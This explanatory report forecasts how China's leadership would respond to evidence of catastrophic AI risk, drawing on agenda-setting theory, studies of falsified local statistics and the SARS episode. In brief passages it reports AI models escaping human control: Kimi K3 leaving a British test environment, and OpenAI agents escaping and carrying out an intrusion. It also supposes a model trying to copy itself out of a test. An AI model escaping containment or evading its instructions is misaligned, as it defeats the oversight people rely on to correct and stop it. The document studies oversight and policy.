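# How China's government might respond to credible evidence of catastrophic AI risk

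## The question and the Chinese system of government

China and the United States lead the world in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and researchers in both countries have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe. If strong evidence of that danger emerged, what would China's leaders do, how quickly would they do it, and what kind of event would prompt them to act? No evidence has yet forced them to decide, so any answer is a forecast. It has to be based on how the Chinese state handled other warnings, including those about SARS and COVID-19, on what its officials have written about AI, and on what they have done about AI so far.

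Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. People might cause a catastrophe by misusing AI to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or AI systems might cause one by acting against human intentions.

Many plans to slow AI down depend on how China would respond. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, which described how AI was already speeding up the company's own research and might one day design its successors without human help. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause. TechCentral.ie reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that a pause would work only if companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopped at the same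 time under rules that everyone could verify. Americans who oppose a pause can argue that China would never join, while those who favour one have to assume that it might, so both are predicting what a small group of people in Beijing would decide.

How quickly the government acts also matters, because Chinese companies publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once others have downloaded it, so a rule issued six months late may come after the model it forbids has spread.

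### Four kinds of evidence, four levels of response

Evidence could reach Beijing as a test result from a foreign laboratory. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of the closed environment in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This counts as foreign evidence because the testers were British. A Chinese laboratory, such as the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, could also produce a similar finding.

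The other two kinds are disasters abroad and disasters in China. The closest event to an AI disaster abroad so far was small. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI and carried out an intrusion. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with the help of a Chinese open-weight model. China has not yet had an AI disaster, but an attack by AI agents that shut down a province's hospitals would be one.

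The possible responses form a scale:

1. Statements and study. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", words that several specialists in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* took as his strongest on the subject up to then.
2. Voluntary standards. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 covers weapons misuse and loss of control and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, but it binds nobody, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.
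3. Binding rules. Companies whose public AI services could sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their language models with the regulator, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.
4. A halt or national emergency measures. The government has yet to take such a step over AI, though its 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, as *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* points out.

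Decisive action means a response at level 3 or 4 that the state enforces nationwide. The definition requires enforcement because Chinese authorities often leave a rule unenforced for years and then apply it in an intense, centrally ordered burst, which scholars call campaign-style enforcement. Some measures are hard to assign to a single level. In May 2026, for example, three agencies jointly issued a policy on AI agents. The Straits Times describes it as guidelines that require developers to be able to block and reverse improper behaviour by agents. The consultancy Trivium China calls it "high-level opinions" that prepare the ground for regulation, which would put it nearer level 2.

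The scale excludes international commitments because a government can sign one without changing much at home, or the reverse. After meeting Xi in November 2026, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

### What "credible" means in Beijing

A scientist would call a test result credible if other people could repeat it. China's leaders would presumably want the result repeated too, but they would also ask who benefits if they believe it.

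The Chinese response to Anthropic's June report suggests how such evidence might be received. Within two weeks, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Its researchers noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing three days before it called for a pause, soon after investors had valued it at $965 billion. They also noted that the report's figures, such as Claude having written over 80% of the code the company merged, impress investors as much as they frighten regulators. And they argued that nobody could verify a pause, because missiles need silos but a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre.

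Only some of this bears on whether the warning is true. A stock market listing does not make the code figure false. The institute's more substantial objections concern the inference from the figure, and it took them from outside China. The American AI specialist Gary Marcus said that faster programming tools under human supervision are different from AI that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that current models lack the understanding of the physical world they would need for that. The institute also quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman on "fear-based marketing". A Chinese adviser could therefore dismiss an American warning using only American quotations. The views of one university institute are not necessarily those of the Politburo, but officials do consult analysts of this kind.

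Anthropic's ties to the American state make matters worse. By June the company had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes as "presumably against China and Iran". In a September essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for the industry to slow down and asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

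Another issue is whether Chinese experts can check the evidence. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which finds security flaws in software, to about 40 organisations and later to about 150, including NATO. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a commentary in the state-run China Daily, criticised the order. *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have asked why Anthropic denies their country access for normal purposes. In August a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, which often signals official thinking, called for a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". It said all the parties to the talks would have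 to draw that line jointly. This comes close to a rule that a danger counts as genuine when Chinese experts have helped to establish it.

Still, Chinese officials believe some of what American companies report. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger defences. So officials can accept a foreign result as proof that a rival holds a weapon, yet reject it as a reason for China to stop building. For a forecast about catastrophic risk, evidence should count as credible only if it convinces the top leaders, after their own people have examined it, that the danger is real and would reach China, whatever they think of its source.

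### Who decides and who informs

Xi Jinping, as general secretary of the Communist Party, leads the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that makes the most important decisions. Below it, the Party's central commissions each set the policy direction for all the ministries working in a given field. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, is the government's cabinet. The Party holds the real power and directs state bodies through reporting lines or through Party committees inside them. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* gives the best public account of how AI fits into this system, though Sheehan warns that parts of it are informed speculation.

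| Body | What it does on AI | Who stands above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs the registration and testing of models before release | The Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries, though without a public mandate | The State Council, through Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang; Vice Premier He Lifeng used to run it |
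| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on where AI is heading; funds national projects | The Party's science and technology commission, which Ding Xuexiang chairs |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes AI in industry; co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of their technical work | The State Council, through Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Gathers intelligence and hunts spies; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities | The State Council on paper; on national security, a Party commission that Xi chairs |

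Nearly all of China's AI regulations have come from bodies in the first column. The leaders above them direct and approve the work but rarely deal with the details, while the State Council has issued the major development plans. A new binding rule on dangerous models would therefore probably start at the CAC. A national halt would involve every body in the table, and probably no one below the Standing Committee could order one.

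China's top leaders can prompt the bureaucracy to act by holding a Politburo study session, at which an invited expert lectures them and Xi then states a policy line. Paul Triolo, a China specialist writing for DigiChina, describes these sessions as a signal of Xi's preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The session on AI took place on April 25, 2025. On June 3, the industry ministry met to turn Xi's instructions into a work plan for putting AI into factories, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. Xi had also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the effect of that call is harder to see. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI doubted at the time that Xi's words would do much to speed up standards bodies that already had detailed work plans.

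Information also has to reach senior leaders. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced China's first AI regulations to their origins and found that academics, bureaucrats and journalists had all shaped them. In an interview republished by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Yao Xu, a co-author of the Fudan analysis, says that Chinese policymaking "isn't a black box". Some of this information is closed to outsiders, though, including the internal reference reports that journalists, officials and scholars write for leaders. On technical questions, the CAC relies on a standards committee, TC260, and the national cybersecurity response centre. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety, which Sheehan expects to become central to how the state understands frontier risks.

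Foreign evidence would have particular difficulty reaching Chinese officials with the power to act on it. Sheehan finds that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or desire to talk. The CAC, which would write the rules, is a domestic, ideological body with little practice in technical exchanges with foreign governments. The obvious organisation for a worried foreign laboratory to contact is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But Chinese agencies competed over who would own such an institute and settled on an association of existing organisations, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sheehan cannot tell whether it has any power beyond what its members already had.

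Provincial governments matter more when an accident happens inside China. Beijing and several provinces have had their own programmes for general AI since 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025). In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) dispute the usual view that the central government runs the system from the top down. A local government that has backed an AI company could well be the first authority to hear of an accident there, and it would have reasons to keep quiet.

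### Security first, and development with it

Officials would interpret any warning through the doctrine of "comprehensive national security", which Xi introduced in 2014. It extends security to the economy, technology, culture and many other areas, and gives priority to political security, which means above all the Party's hold on power. The government restated the doctrine in May 2025 in a white paper, a tool of public communication. *Sources of instability* (von Sydow, 2025) describes the white paper as precise about foreign threats and vague about domestic ones, with an undertone of worry about stability at home.

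Language adds to the ambiguity, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally even when the translated phrases match. For example, Chen Yixin's September essay listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability came first, cyber threats came second, and human extinction did not appear, as the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out.

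The doctrine does leave room for catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer remark that an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. Described that way, loss of control is a political security problem and so belongs at the top of the list. A warning in those terms might be more effective than one about the fate of humanity.

Official documents also repeatedly call for "balancing development and security". Almost any policy fits this formula, so what matters is how much weight the leadership gives each side, and that changes. From 2020 to 2022 the leadership cracked down on technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared, according to Sheehan, alarm at falling behind the United States led the leaders to reconsider how much to control these companies and how much to encourage them. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that development still outweighed risk, in practice as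 well as in rhetoric.

### Five forecasts

People who know this system disagree about what it would do with credible evidence of catastrophe. Their forecasts can be put as five rivals, though one may hold for a foreign test result and another for a disaster at home:

1. Fast and forceful action: once convinced, the leaders would use their central power to impose binding rules or a halt within weeks.
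2. Concealment followed by overreaction: officials would hide or soften the bad news until it got out, and the centre would then clamp down harder than the problem required.
3. Dismissal as a foreign manoeuvre: the leaders would take the evidence for an attempt to hold China back, and would change little.
4. Acceleration to win the race: the leaders would believe the evidence and conclude that China must master so powerful a technology first.
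5. Bargaining for an international agreement: the leaders would treat the danger as a shared one and offer limits on Chinese AI in return for limits on American AI, or for other concessions.

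## How warnings reach the top: theories and statistical tests

All five forecasts depend on what China's leaders know and when they learn it. Political scientists have several explanations of how information reaches those leaders or gets held up at lower levels of the state, and economists have tested parts of these explanations by checking official figures for signs of tampering.

### Six routes to the leaders' attention

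No government can work on every problem at once, so problems compete for attention. Wang (2008), in *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting*, sorted the ways of winning that competition in China by who raises the problem and how far the public takes part:

| Who raises it | Little public involvement | Much public involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | Closed door: they decide among themselves | Mobilisation: they decide, then campaign for support |
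| Advisers | Inside access: they write to the leaders privately | Reach-out: they go public to overcome resistance inside the government |
| Citizens | Outside access: they write to the leaders, who rarely read letters from people without some standing | Popular pressure: public anger forces the issue |

A laboratory's warning about a dangerous model would most naturally travel through inside access, which can be very fast. On August 23, 1950, staff officers in Beijing concluded that American troops would probably land at Inchon in Korea, most likely on September 15. Their report alerted Mao Zedong, who began to deploy forces for the worst case. The prediction was right, and nobody in China had a reason to block it, since it concerned an enemy's plans. According to Wang, inside access under Mao mostly served national security, and the reports came mainly from military staff and intelligence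 agencies. That pattern would fit a warning about an American model, but not one about a model in which a Chinese city has invested.

Advisers whose warnings are ignored inside the system sometimes go public. National surveys in 1993, 1996 and 2003 showed medical costs rising and insurance cover shrinking. In spring 2005 a research centre under the State Council, working with the World Health Organization, concluded that China's market-based medical reform had failed, but its reports appeared in an internal journal and drew little attention. In June Ge Yanfeng, an official at the centre, repeated the conclusion to journalists. The public vocally agreed, and the government later promised health cover for all city residents and help restoring the rural health scheme. That was about nine years after the surveys could first have shown the trend.

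Popular pressure is usually the slowest route, because concern has to spread from a few committed people to a large public. It works faster after a focusing event, a disaster or accident that draws everyone's attention at once. In 2000 and 2001, newspapers in Guangzhou published at least six critical stories about the system under which police detained migrants who lacked the right papers, but few people noticed. On March 20, 2003, a young man, Sun Zhigang, died of a beating in a Guangzhou detention centre. A student posted the case on an internet forum that journalists read, and the story spread across the country. In June, three months after his death, the State Council abolished the detention system.

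An AI disaster in China could have the same effect. But Wang wrote before Xi Jinping took power, when newspapers and campaign groups had more freedom than they have now. AI adds a further complication because the CAC both regulates public AI services and polices the internet. The agency whose rules had failed would therefore help decide how much people could read about the failure.

A victory by this route may also be temporary. In 2003 the planning commission approved dams on the Nu River in Yunnan. Environmental groups wrote to the State Council and campaigned in the press, and Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project about six months later, in February 2004. Local officials then pressed for a decision, supporters of the dams wrote their own letters, and the central government had still not decided when Wang's article appeared. *The Nu River Campaign and Changes in Governmental Agenda-Setting*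 recounts that the issue had first reached the official agenda in 1999, behind closed doors.

The closed-door model matters more for the response than for the warning. A sudden order to stop training large AI models would probably come out of a few private meetings. Leaders who decide this way can act quickly, but they find out late what they have overlooked. China's 1988 price reform also came out of a few private meetings, and the Politburo approved the plan to free most prices without seeking public support. When the government published the plan on August 19, people rushed to the shops and emptied their savings accounts, and inflation reached 18.8% that year.

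### Internal reference reports

Inside access depends on internal reference reports, some of which go directly to top leaders. Wang describes leaders reading such reports, commenting on them and passing them around almost every day. The comments matter because ministries treat them as instructions. For example, Wen suspended the Nu River dams with a comment on a report from the planning commission. In the mid-2000s, the State Council's general office also began sending leaders a daily digest of what people were writing online. News of fake milk powder in the city of Fuyang reached them that way.

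The advantage of this channel for a worried researcher at a Chinese laboratory is that a report can bypass the city and provincial governments. How often it works is unknown, because Wang's examples are mostly warnings that leaders acted on, and the ones they ignored are presumably in closed archives. The channel can also be slow. At the end of 1969, a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua wrote from West Germany that the Soviet Union still cared more about Europe than about attacking China. Mao and Zhou Enlai valued the analysis, but they didn't meet the reporter until July 1972.

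An author also has to think about how readers will take the report. An author who wrote that a new Chinese model might escape human control would be questioning a development policy that Xi has personally endorsed, a risk that would not arise if the model were American.

### Why the centre knows less than it could

Rulers who punish criticism hear less of it, so they cannot tell whether a quiet public is content. Political scientists call this the dictator's information problem. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), which compares communist Bulgaria with China, argues that communist governments understand the problem and build institutions to reduce it: secret police, internal journalism and complaints offices. Citizens volunteer information if they expect the state to act on it. But these institutions developed mainly to detect discontent and enemies. Nobody outside a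 company can complain about how its model behaved in a private test, so on this account leaders would learn about harm to the public sooner than about a near miss in a laboratory.

Jeremy Wallace's *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022) describes how the leadership after Mao judged local officials by a few numbers, above all economic growth, and left much else alone. Officials pursued those numbers and sometimes faked them, while problems that nobody measured, including debt, corruption and pollution, grew. Wallace sees Xi's turn towards inspections and ideology as partly a response to the failure of this system. If local officials earn credit for AI investment and for the number of factories using AI, but nobody counts dangerous incidents, Beijing will hear much more about investment and adoption than about the incidents.

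Evidence from the one-child policy suggests that China's leaders did not discount officials' reports enough. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) found in *The Limits of Meritocracy* that mayors who reported good results in enforcing the policy were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of enforcement that mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The pattern fits a government that wants to reward competence but underestimates how hard it is to verify performance.

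Information also gets stuck between agencies. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how officials decided on large energy projects. They found that authority below the top was split among ministries and provinces that could not give one another orders. Agencies had to bargain, any of several could delay a decision, and disputes rose until they reached someone who outranked everyone involved. Scholars call this fragmented authoritarianism. *Dynamics of Policy Change in Authoritarian Countries* notes that later research has added other participants, such as experts and social organisations that supply decision-makers with information, but top leaders and bureaucrats remain the main ones. For AI, the theory predicts slow compromise among the CAC, the industry ministry and the planners unless the Standing Committee steps in. It also predicts that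 one agency could hold an alarming result for months while arguing with the others about its meaning.

The same structure affects reporting. Pan and Chen (2018) explain in *Concealing Corruption* that most local offices answer to both the Party leaders of their own area and the equivalent office one level up. The local leaders control promotions, so their wishes usually come first. A few agencies, including customs, the statistics bureau and state security, answer mainly to their own headquarters. The MSS can therefore report to Beijing without going through local leaders, unlike local propaganda departments. A domestic AI warning might be more likely to reach Beijing if the MSS handled it, although the MSS would then decide how to describe it.

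### Neglect, then a campaign

Angela Zhang's *High Wire* (2024), a study of how China regulates its technology companies, explains why lax regulation and harsh crackdowns alternate. The top leaders hold the power but have little time for any one industry. Regulators hesitate to restrain companies that the leaders seem to favour, so problems accumulate. When the leaders finally signal alarm, agencies compete to show zeal, and hardly anyone dares to urge moderation. News of the economic damage then reaches the leaders as slowly as news of the original problem did, and they eventually relax the pressure.

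In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. By 2022 the leadership was again promising to support the industry. Applied to AI, the account predicts concealment followed by overreaction, which is the second of the five forecasts, and implies that the overreaction would probably fade.

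The centre uses campaign-style enforcement to overcome fragmentation when it wants quick results. Wang divides a classic mobilisation of the Mao era into five phases. The centre issues an instruction, officials spread it downwards with heavy propaganda, and people gather to study it. The authorities then publicise good and bad model cases, and finally build a consensus on how to carry out the instruction. When speed mattered, the instruction had to reach everyone within 24 hours. Later leaders used the method less often but never gave it up. Wang considers this kind of persuasion much cheaper than coercion or payment, but says its effects do not last.

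A campaign could therefore shut down training runs across China within days of a decision, but it would be less suited to checking every new model for years afterwards.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why an official might keep quiet, and what would change that decision. Suppose engineers at a company find that their new model tried to copy itself out of a test environment. The city has invested in the company, and the city official responsible must decide whether to tell the province. The numbers in this example are invented, and they measure damage to the official's career in points.

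An official who raises the alarm loses *c* points for certain, because investors leave and superiors ask who approved the project. If the official hides the result instead, superiors find out with probability *p* and impose a penalty of *F* points, so the expected loss is *p* × *F*. An official who cares only about their career will therefore hide the result whenever *p* × *F* is less than *c*.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty if discovered | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
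| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reporting | 10 | 10% | 40 | 4 | Hide |
| A rival channel exists | 10 | 37% | 40 | 14.8 | Report |
| Test records go straight to Beijing | 10 | 80% | 40 | 32 | Report |
| Rival channel, light penalty for leaving things out | 10 | 37% | 15 | 5.6 | Hide |
| Rival channel, harsher penalties for accidents and for hiding | 40 | 37% | 60 | 22.2 | Hide |

The rival channel might be a state security bureau or a second laboratory with a 30% chance of discovering the problem independently. The problem stays hidden only if both channels miss it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of discovery is 37%. That is enough to change the official's mind, since the tipping point is 10/40, or 25%. Automatic transmission of test records raises the chance of discovery well above that point.

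In the fourth row, the official sends up a truthful report that omits the worst finding. An omission is harder to punish than a lie, so hiding is again the better choice for the official. The last row shows that harsher penalties can discourage reporting. If Beijing announces that any AI accident will end careers, the penalty for hiding rises, but so does the penalty for reporting, and the official is better off reporting only if the chance of discovery reaches 67%.

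The calculation is unfair to many officials because it leaves out conscience and fear of the danger itself. It also leaves out timing, since an official who expects to move to another province next year may count on someone else being in charge when the problem surfaces.

### What happens at the threshold

If officials think this way, their figures should look odd wherever a small change in a number could greatly affect a career. In 2004 a new programme set each province "death ceilings", which limited deaths from different types of accident, and exceeding one hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared reported deaths with these ceilings. If the counts were honest, they should have landed just above a ceiling about as often as just below it. Instead, for every category of accident, the number of reports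 dropped sharply just above the ceiling.

No government controls accidents precisely enough to stop at exactly the permitted number, though a province near its limit may have tightened safety for the rest of the period. Fisman and Wang call the pattern suggestive of manipulation. They also found that deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, so the programme may have saved lives as well as leading officials to manipulate the figures. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to imagine being the safety inspector, who can either improve safety or manipulate the measure.

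Air quality data allowed a stricter test because researchers could examine daily readings. From 2006 to 2010, Chinese cities earned up to 20 points in an official assessment for their share of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed below 100. A city scored nothing if fewer than 30% of its days qualified and the full 20 points if more than 85% did. Between those thresholds the score rose linearly, so one more blue-sky day a year added about a tenth of a point. An official could gain that by altering a single reading on a day just over the limit.

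For *Effortless Perfection* (2013), Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused about 74% of the days that missed the target. Their test compares the density of readings just above the cut-off (*f*⁺) with the density just below it (*f*⁻), using ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻. This difference should be close to zero if readings are reported accurately. A clearly negative value means that readings that should lie just above the cut-off are missing.

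The test flagged 61 cities, about 55% of those with a result. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would flag five or six. The study found no evidence of suspicious reporting for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day qualified. It also compared similar cities in pairs and found that suspicious reports were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility. Still air lets pollution build up, and residents are less likely to doubt a low pollution figure on a clear day.

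Ghanem and Zhang say only that this evidence is consistent with manipulation. Cities sometimes closed factories to gain blue-sky days, which would bring readings below the cutoff by actually reducing pollution, but should not produce a sudden break exactly at the cutoff. The test also does not detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading.

### Leaving things out

Pan and Chen could observe concealment more directly, because in December 2014 someone leaked the emails of a propaganda department in south central China. The department served a prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. Part of its job was to collect complaints that citizens posted online and report them to the province. Its files contained both the complaints it reported and the ones it withheld.

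Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 distinct items and sent 590 of them, or 42%, to the province. It sent 17 of the 78 items, or 22%, that accused the prefecture's own government of wrongdoing. (The article's text gives 31%, which does not match the counts in its table.) It sent 38% of accusations against counties that at least two of the prefecture's leaders came from or had worked in, and 50% of those against other counties.

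After Pan and Chen controlled for a complaint's tone and subject and the number of people it affected, accusations against the prefecture were still about 21 percentage points less likely to be reported upward. The evidence that personal ties to a county matter is weaker, because in that analysis their effect is significant only at the loosest conventional level. Two other results are discouraging for anyone with a serious warning. Complaints about problems that affected many people were reported upward less often than complaints about one person or household, and the most positive complaints were reported upward more often than the most negative.

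The department seldom needed to lie or delete anything. About 84% of the complaints appeared on websites that the prefecture could not censor, and most stayed publicly visible. The province could have found them but apparently did not look. Pan and Chen suggest that a superior might prefer not to look because one who lacks the means to monitor subordinates properly can plead innocence when a scandal breaks.

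These emails come from one prefecture, and the province may have learned some of the same facts by telephone. But in a random sample of 54 other prefectures, 45 had the same combination of ambitious local leaders and provincial superiors with less left to gain. The emails cover only reporting from prefecture to province, and nobody has comparable data on what ministers leave out when they report to the Standing Committee.

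### What the monitors changed

In the worked example, automatic monitoring makes hiding pointless. China tried such monitoring with air pollution. Until 2012, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them with no outside check. Then the government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The first group of cities had to join by January 2013 and the second by January 2014. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden change in the figures when a city joined would suggest that its bureau had been misreporting them.

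In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2020), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after each city's switch, adjusting for weather and season. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The jump in reported PM10 was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline, which were less likely to have picked a convenient date to hide earlier cheating.

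Results varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically significant rise, and in 12 the estimated rise exceeded 75 micrograms. Greenstone and colleagues kept the figure of 35% in the 2022 journal version of the study. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives roughly 30%, an average across the individual cities.

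Poorer cities under-reported more in this study, whereas Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of manipulation in richer ones. The results don't necessarily conflict, because this study measured the size of the gap at the time of the switch, while Ghanem and Zhang measured confidence that a city had cheated at one cut-off in the previous decade. But together they give no reliable basis for guessing whether a rich technology centre such as Hangzhou would report an AI incident more honestly than a poor inland city.

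Cheating continued after monitoring was automated. *China's parliamentary delegates attack air quality fraud*, published by Dialogue Earth, describes delegates' anger that some cities' figures kept improving while the environment got worse. Dialogue Earth also reports that the environment ministry announced a two-year investigation into faked air data in April 2015. Officials who can no longer edit the figures can still interfere with the instruments, and Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors. Pressure in one area can also lead to manipulation in another. *E vs G*, a 2025 conference paper, links the new monitoring system to companies manipulating their reported earnings.

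The push for honest pollution data came partly from abroad. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of PM2.5, a finer kind of particle, and American consulates in four other cities followed. Their readings were more detailed than the official statistics and typically showed worse pollution. Years later, *Local Monitoring Stations Under Report Air Pollution in China* still reported significant differences between readings from local governments' stations and the American ones. Greenstone and colleagues describe how the embassy's readings, along with the Beijing Olympics and posts by celebrities, made people doubt the official figures. The government revised its air standards in 2012 and then built the network, so binding national action came four to five years after the first foreign readings.

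The American embassy's smog readings are an encouraging precedent for foreign test results, but they had two advantages that a foreign laboratory's finding about a frontier model lacks. People in Beijing could see the smog for themselves, and China did not want to leave measuring it to the Americans.

### From counted deaths to test results

Most of these studies worked because the hidden fact left a trace elsewhere. Satellites recorded the haze, and the complaints were still online. When a Chinese company tests an unreleased model, the only trace may be a file on its own servers, so discovery is probably less likely than it was for pollution. But once the company publishes the model with open weights, any competent laboratory in the world can repeat the test. The British institute whose test environment Kimi K3 escaped did not need Moonshot's permission to look for dangerous behaviour. The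 Chinese practice of releasing open-weight models therefore creates a rival channel for warnings, but only after the models can no longer be recalled.

The company that built a model would usually learn of a danger before any official did, so a warning could be lost before it reached the government. The company can also avoid finding out. A city always has air that can be measured, but a developer can choose not to test whether its model helps with biological weapons and then truthfully report no bad results. Counting only cases where someone hides a known danger would therefore understate the problem.

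If China adopts binding limits on dangerous capabilities, the death ceilings suggest that suspiciously many models would score just inside the limit. Developers could repeat a test until they got a good result, much as cities could blame faulty equipment and discard their dirtiest hours when a day's PM10 average required only 12 hours of data. Sending every test record automatically to the CAC would help. But unlike a PM10 reading, a record of a model evading its instructions needs an expert to say whether it is alarming, and the developer might employ most of the people qualified to judge.

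Concealment matters more for some of the four kinds of evidence than for others. Local officials cannot suppress a foreign laboratory's result or a disaster abroad, because the news would reach Beijing through embassies, the MSS and the foreign press. The difficulty would be getting the leaders to believe it. A Chinese laboratory's result is the most vulnerable to concealment, especially if the laboratory depends on a city's money. A disaster in China falls in between. Nobody could hide the failure of a province's hospital computers, but officials could hide AI's role for weeks by blaming ordinary hackers.

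Some of the most embarrassing complaints in the leaked emails still got through, however. Suppose, for illustration, that each warning about a Chinese model had a 22% chance of being passed up, the same as an accusation against the prefecture, and that the warnings were independent. A single warning would probably fail, but there would be a 71% chance that at least one of five got through. Real warnings are less independent, because an official who buries the first has a reason to bury the second. After SARS, the central government built a system for hospitals to report infectious diseases to it directly, but local authorities in Wuhan still silenced doctors.

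## SARS, 2002 to 2004: concealment, exposure and reversal

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, first appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. By the following summer it had infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349, out of about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths worldwide. Of the five forecasts, concealment followed by overreaction fits the episode best, though not perfectly.

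### Five months

Most of the dates below come from the political scientist Yanzhong Huang's analysis in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) and from a World Health Organization (WHO) timeline (2003).

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 16, 2002 | First known case, in the city of Foshan | |
| January 2, 2003 | Health experts visiting the city of Heyuan diagnose a viral infection | 47 |
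| January 27 | A "top secret" expert report reaches Guangdong's health bureau | 25 |
| February 11 | Guangdong announces 305 cases; the health ministry reports them to the WHO | 15 |
| March 15 | The WHO issues a global alert | 32 |
| April 2 | The WHO advises against travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong; the State Council discusses SARS | 18 |
| April 9 | *Time* publishes the disclosures of a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong | 7 |
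| April 17 | The Politburo Standing Committee orders officials to stop hiding cases | 8 |
| April 20 | The health minister and Beijing's mayor lose their posts | 3 |
| June 24 | The WHO lifts its advice against travel to Beijing | 65 |

Doctors responded fairly well. One treating a patient from Heyuan quickly alerted the local disease control station, and experts from the health ministry reached Guangdong on January 20. But only the province's top health officials could open the report that followed, and for three days none of them was available. The health bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, when most of their staff had left for the Chinese New Year holiday. Secrecy also stopped Guangdong from warning other provinces or Hong Kong.

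Sharing the report openly might have helped less than one would hope, because it did not mention that the disease seemed very contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February, nearly half of the 900 patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were health workers.

Local officials who stayed silent were mostly obeying the law. Any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. The law required officials to report certain diseases, but "atypical pneumonia" was not on the list because nobody had foreseen it. Officials could therefore ignore it without breaking a rule.

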